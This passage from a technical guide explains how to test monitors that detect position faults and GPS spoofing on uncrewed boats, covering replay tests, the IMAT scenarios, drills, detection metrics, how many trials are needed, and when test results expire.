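| Slow drift | Move the boat off its line at 37 m a minute while its report stays on the line | Harbour radar, depth |
| Frozen value | Repeat the last position, or hold the receiver's accuracy figure at 1 | The residual test; an alarm for readings that never change |
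| Silent fallback | Replace GNSS positions with dead reckoning but keep the GNSS label | An alarm for residuals that stay too small |
| False "all well" | Report the sonar as working while every depth reads 0.4 m | The check on variation in depth |

Each kind of fault needs testing at several sizes and starting times. A frozen position reading, for example, is easy to detect on a moving boat because, as Dagdilelis and colleagues point out, the error grows at the boat's speed. On a boat holding position, the same fault makes almost no difference until the boat moves.

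The test should also include errors of scale, such as the one that destroyed the Mars Climate Orbiter. *How to spot outliers* (2026), which tests monitors of financial data, includes them among eight kinds of inserted error but leaves them out where they would look like normal variation. A vehicle operator should still test such an error if it is dangerous, because a monitor that misses it needs another source of data.

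### Replaying past voyages

A replay test adds an error to recorded telemetry and feeds it to the monitoring software. It is inexpensive, and the tester knows exactly when the error began. The recordings should come from voyages on which an independent source confirmed the position, and should not be the ones used to set the thresholds.

Dagdilelis and colleagues added a sideways drift of 20 metres a minute to the satellite positions from their sea trials, starting it at 1,000 different moments. In the case they describe in detail, a detector that assumed normally distributed errors raised the alarm after 9 minutes, when the drift had reached 180 metres. A detector that estimated the distribution of the errors from recent data raised it after 5.8 minutes, when the drift had reached 116 metres.

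These times are probably better than an operator would get, because the researchers chose the detectors' settings to do well on the same 1,000 cases. Both detectors compare two moving windows of data from the same voyage. Once a steady drift fills both windows, the difference between them stops growing, so a much slower drift might never raise the alarm. The researchers set the threshold aiming for one false alarm a year, or one in about 6.4 million readings. A full day at sea produces only about 17,400 readings, so a short trial can't confirm that rate.

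A replay can also go wrong because the recorded boat doesn't react to the error. Suppose the tester moves the reported position 150 metres north. In the replay, the position leaves the corridor and the off-track alarm keeps sounding. At sea, the autopilot would steer south until the reported position was back in the corridor, and the alarm would clear. To imitate this, the tester should leave the reported track alone and change the evidence of the boat's actual position, by moving the radar track 150 metres south and making the soundings 3 metres shallower.

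Headings are harder to imitate because the autopilot changes them in response to drift. A boat moving at 2 metres per second would have to steer about 14 degrees off its usual heading to follow a false drift of half a metre per second. A test of the dead-reckoning check therefore needs a simulator in which the autopilot responds.

Test recordings also need to be long enough for the detector to respond. In *Detecting Maritime GPS Spoofing Attacks Based on NMEA Sentence Integrity Monitoring*, Spravil, Hemminghaus and colleagues (2023) simulated attacks on a ship in which the attacker replayed old signals, relayed real ones with a delay, or built false ones that slowly shifted the position. Each recording lasts two minutes. The cumulative-sum test can need 75 minutes to detect a drift of 0.2 metres per second, so these recordings are too short to show whether it would detect one that slow.

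### The IMAT scenarios

Norway's IMAT project (2018–2022) offers scenarios that other operators can copy. *Integrated Maritime Autonomous Transport Systems* (2022), from SINTEF, the research institute that coordinated the project, describes the equipment in the Trondheimsfjord, which included radars on opposite shores, an AIS base station, cameras and a control centre that could operate vessels remotely.

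The project listed nine scenarios, from planning a voyage to approaching a harbour. Three bear directly on detecting departures:

- **Route deviation.** An uncrewed boat left its planned route, and the software warned the operator. When the boat returned, the operator checked that it stayed on the route after the warning had cleared.
- **Sensor mismatch.** A program changed the boat's AIS position in real time. Outside radar cover, the shore had no radar position to compare with it. Inside radar cover, the software found the mismatch and ignored the false AIS message.
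- **Lost shore sensors.** The shore centre loses its connection to some of its own sensors. An operator who copies this scenario should check that the display shows which areas radar no longer covers, because an empty screen can look like a quiet one.

SINTEF presents these as demonstrations and gives no detection rates. It treats route deviation and false positions as separate scenarios, but a silent departure combines them, so a test should have the boat leave its route while its AIS track continues along it. A further run could repeat this with one radar switched off. The tester should also check that the operator gets a message when the software ignores a position.

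### Simulator exercises and unannounced drills

Replays test the software but not the person who has to act on the alarm. In a simulator, operators can practise cases that would be dangerous at sea, such as a false position near a sandbank. However, they expect something to happen, so they are likely to respond faster than on an ordinary shift. Exercises can also serve other purposes. The BOAUT trials, for example, examined how practitioners reason and did not measure detection.

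An unannounced drill gives a more realistic response time. A colleague feeds altered telemetry to the operator's screen while the boat navigates on its real data. A second supervisor watches the real data and can stop the drill at once. The boat should be in open water, where any command the operator might reasonably send is harmless.

Drills also make alerts more worth checking. A weekly drill gives the centre with ten vessels 14 more alerts every 100 days that the operator ought to act on, which raises the share of such alerts from about 3 to about 31 per cent. But operators may dismiss a real alert as a drill, so nobody should reveal that an alert was a drill until the operator has finished responding.

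### What to measure

Four measures describe how well the arrangement works:

- **Share detected before the alert limit.** This is the number of inserted errors that raised an alarm in time, divided by all inserted errors. An alarm after the limit counts as a miss.
- **Time from onset to alarm.** The clock starts when the error starts, which may be long before anyone could see it.
- **Time from alarm to action.** This ends when the vehicle begins to carry out the command.
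- **False alarms per vehicle-day.** The tester counts these on voyages without inserted errors.

The survey boat shows why the first measure is not enough. Suppose its alert limit is 150 metres and a false position takes it south at 37 metres a minute. The alarm sounds after two and a half minutes, when the boat is 93 metres off its line, so the trial counts as a detection. If the operator sends a stop command 40 seconds later and the boat takes 5 seconds to stop, it ends up 120 metres off. If the operator takes three minutes to send the command, the boat ends up about 207 metres off, past the edge of the sandbank at 200 metres.

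Average detection delay can mislead because it leaves out the errors a monitor misses. A monitor that catches five of ten drifts after 4 minutes each averages 4 minutes. Another that catches those five equally fast and the other five after 10 minutes averages 7, although it is clearly better. *PaAno* (2026), on detecting anomalies in series of readings, warns about two scoring habits that inflate results. One is point adjustment, which usually credits a monitor with a whole anomaly if it flags any moment of it. The other is choosing the threshold after seeing the test data.

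Detection and false alarm rates need to be judged together, because raising the first can also raise the second. In *HEP Statistical Inference for UAV Fault Detection* (2026), a detector for damaged drone propellers found 80 per cent of the damage, with false alarms on 20 per cent of healthy data. Finding 95 per cent raised the false alarm rate to 69 per cent. At one test every 250 seconds, a 20 per cent rate would mean about 70 false alarms per vehicle per day.

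The records need enough detail to support these measures. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that a log that counts failures without separating missed alarms from false ones can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to be cautious. It recommends logging the software version and the inputs behind each decision, and judging each decision by a rule fixed in advance. It also notes that a safe outcome after an intervention doesn't show that the intervention was necessary. If an operator stops the boat and nothing happens, someone has to work out from the earlier data where it was heading.

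### How many trials

As with the sampled parcels, a monitor that misses a fraction p of errors has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of passing all n trials. The usual upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet had a particular complication. The rule works when there are more than about 30 trials.

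| Trials without a miss | Miss rate is probably below | Chance that a monitor that misses 5% would pass |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 21% |
| 60 | 5% | 5% |
| 100 | 3% | 0.6% |
| 300 | 1% | Almost none |

Thirty trials without a miss are weak evidence that the monitoring works. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that it misses no more than 1 per cent of departures takes about 300 trials without a miss, or about 470 if there is one miss. At one drill a week, 300 drills would take almost six years, so most of the trials have to be replays. Drills can give only a rough estimate of how people respond.

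The rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real errors. A thousand starting times on one voyage share the same coast, weather and receiver, so they count for far fewer than a thousand independent trials. Thirty trials of each of the five errors show only that the miss rate for each kind is probably below 10 per cent, even though there are 150 trials in total.

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) corrects for an unrepresentative mix of tests by weighting each class of test by its frequency in operation. Suppose a monitor misses 1 of 100 jumps and 20 of 100 slow drifts, or 10.5 per cent overall. If 90 per cent of real errors are jumps, the weighted miss rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20%, or 2.9 per cent. That is a fair figure for accidental faults, but an attacker can choose a slow drift every time, so the miss rate to plan for in an attack is 20 per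 cent.

Testing alone cannot establish very low miss rates. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that showing a failure rate of one in a billion would take about three billion runs. It reduces the number of runs needed by proving that a program handles some cases correctly and testing only the rest. An operator can do something similar on a small scale. If engineers can establish from the code that a simple rule always catches 90 per cent of the expected errors, 30 trials without a miss on the remaining 10 per cent are enough to support an overall limit of 1 per cent on the miss rate.

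The same calculation applies to false alarms. Showing a rate below one a month per vehicle takes about 90 vehicle-days without a false alarm. Ten boats could do this in nine days, but results from nine days of calm weather are weak evidence of the rate in winter.

### Why inserted errors flatter the monitor

The tester can insert only errors that somebody has thought of, and the monitor's designers have probably thought of them too. *A False Sense of Security?* (Kus, Wolsing and colleagues, 2022) examined this problem in software that detects attacks on industrial control systems. Developers had reported detection rates above 99 per cent, but they had trained and tested their detectors on the same types of attack. When the researchers left a type out of the training, detection of some types fell to between 3.2 and 14.7 per cent.

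Rule-based monitors have a milder version of this problem, because engineers adjust thresholds until the known cases pass. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) notes more generally that developers may have calibrated a system to pass the test. Test conditions can also be easy. According to *A Unified Statistical Framework for Multicopter Propeller Damage Diagnosis* (2026), most real-flight tests of drone fault detectors use hovering or short missions.

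Asking experts for test scenarios is a sensible way to start, but it leaves out whatever they didn't imagine. In a Swedish project on autonomous ships, for example, the research institute RISE held a workshop where experts identified hazards, and used the results to select simulator scenarios.

Outside testers can choose errors without telling the monitor's developers, and the developers can hold back one kind of error while setting the thresholds, as Kus and colleagues did. Accident reports supply errors that few people would invent, such as the Rosco Poplar's unchanging accuracy figure. The operator's own incidents are just as useful, and the operator can replay every unexplained discrepancy as a test, including those that turned out to be harmless.

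Monitoring can also be tested on real operating data. *HydroGEM* (2025), on software that finds faults in river-flow records, reports one test on American records with inserted errors and another on Canadian operational data, and argues that the two together are stronger evidence than either alone. Even so, a miss rate of 1 per cent on inserted errors applies only to errors like the ones inserted.

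### When a passed test expires

A test result applies only to the system and conditions tested. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that testing supports a reliability claim only for the same version of the software, which can make the necessary testing impractical if updates are frequent. Replays ease this problem for monitoring software because a computer can repeat all 300 after each update.

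Test results still count after conditions change, but they count for less. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a driverless car that moves from winter to summer operation in the same city. If the assessor is 90 per cent confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, a thousand winter runs without a failure replace only about 120 summer runs, and each further winter run adds less than the last. The calculation assumes that the car itself hasn't changed, so it doesn't justify counting tests made before a software update.

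| Change | What it can undo | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Software update, aboard or ashore | Thresholds, fallback modes, message formats | All replays, then one live test of each error |
| New receiver, cable or switch | The independence of the sources | The tracing of inputs, then a live test with the receiver unplugged |
| New route or season | The assumed spread of currents and radar errors | Logs from voyages with a confirmed position, then replays with local data |
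| New operators, or more vehicles for each | The time from alarm to action | Simulator exercises and drills |
| No known change | Settings that someone altered and forgot | A short test before each mission and a full one every year |

The short test can take a minute. Before the survey boat leaves, a colleague adds 300 metres to its reported position and the operator confirms that the alarm sounds at the desk. On the Royal Majesty, unplugging the antenna in port and listening for the bridge alarm would have shown that the installer had never connected it.
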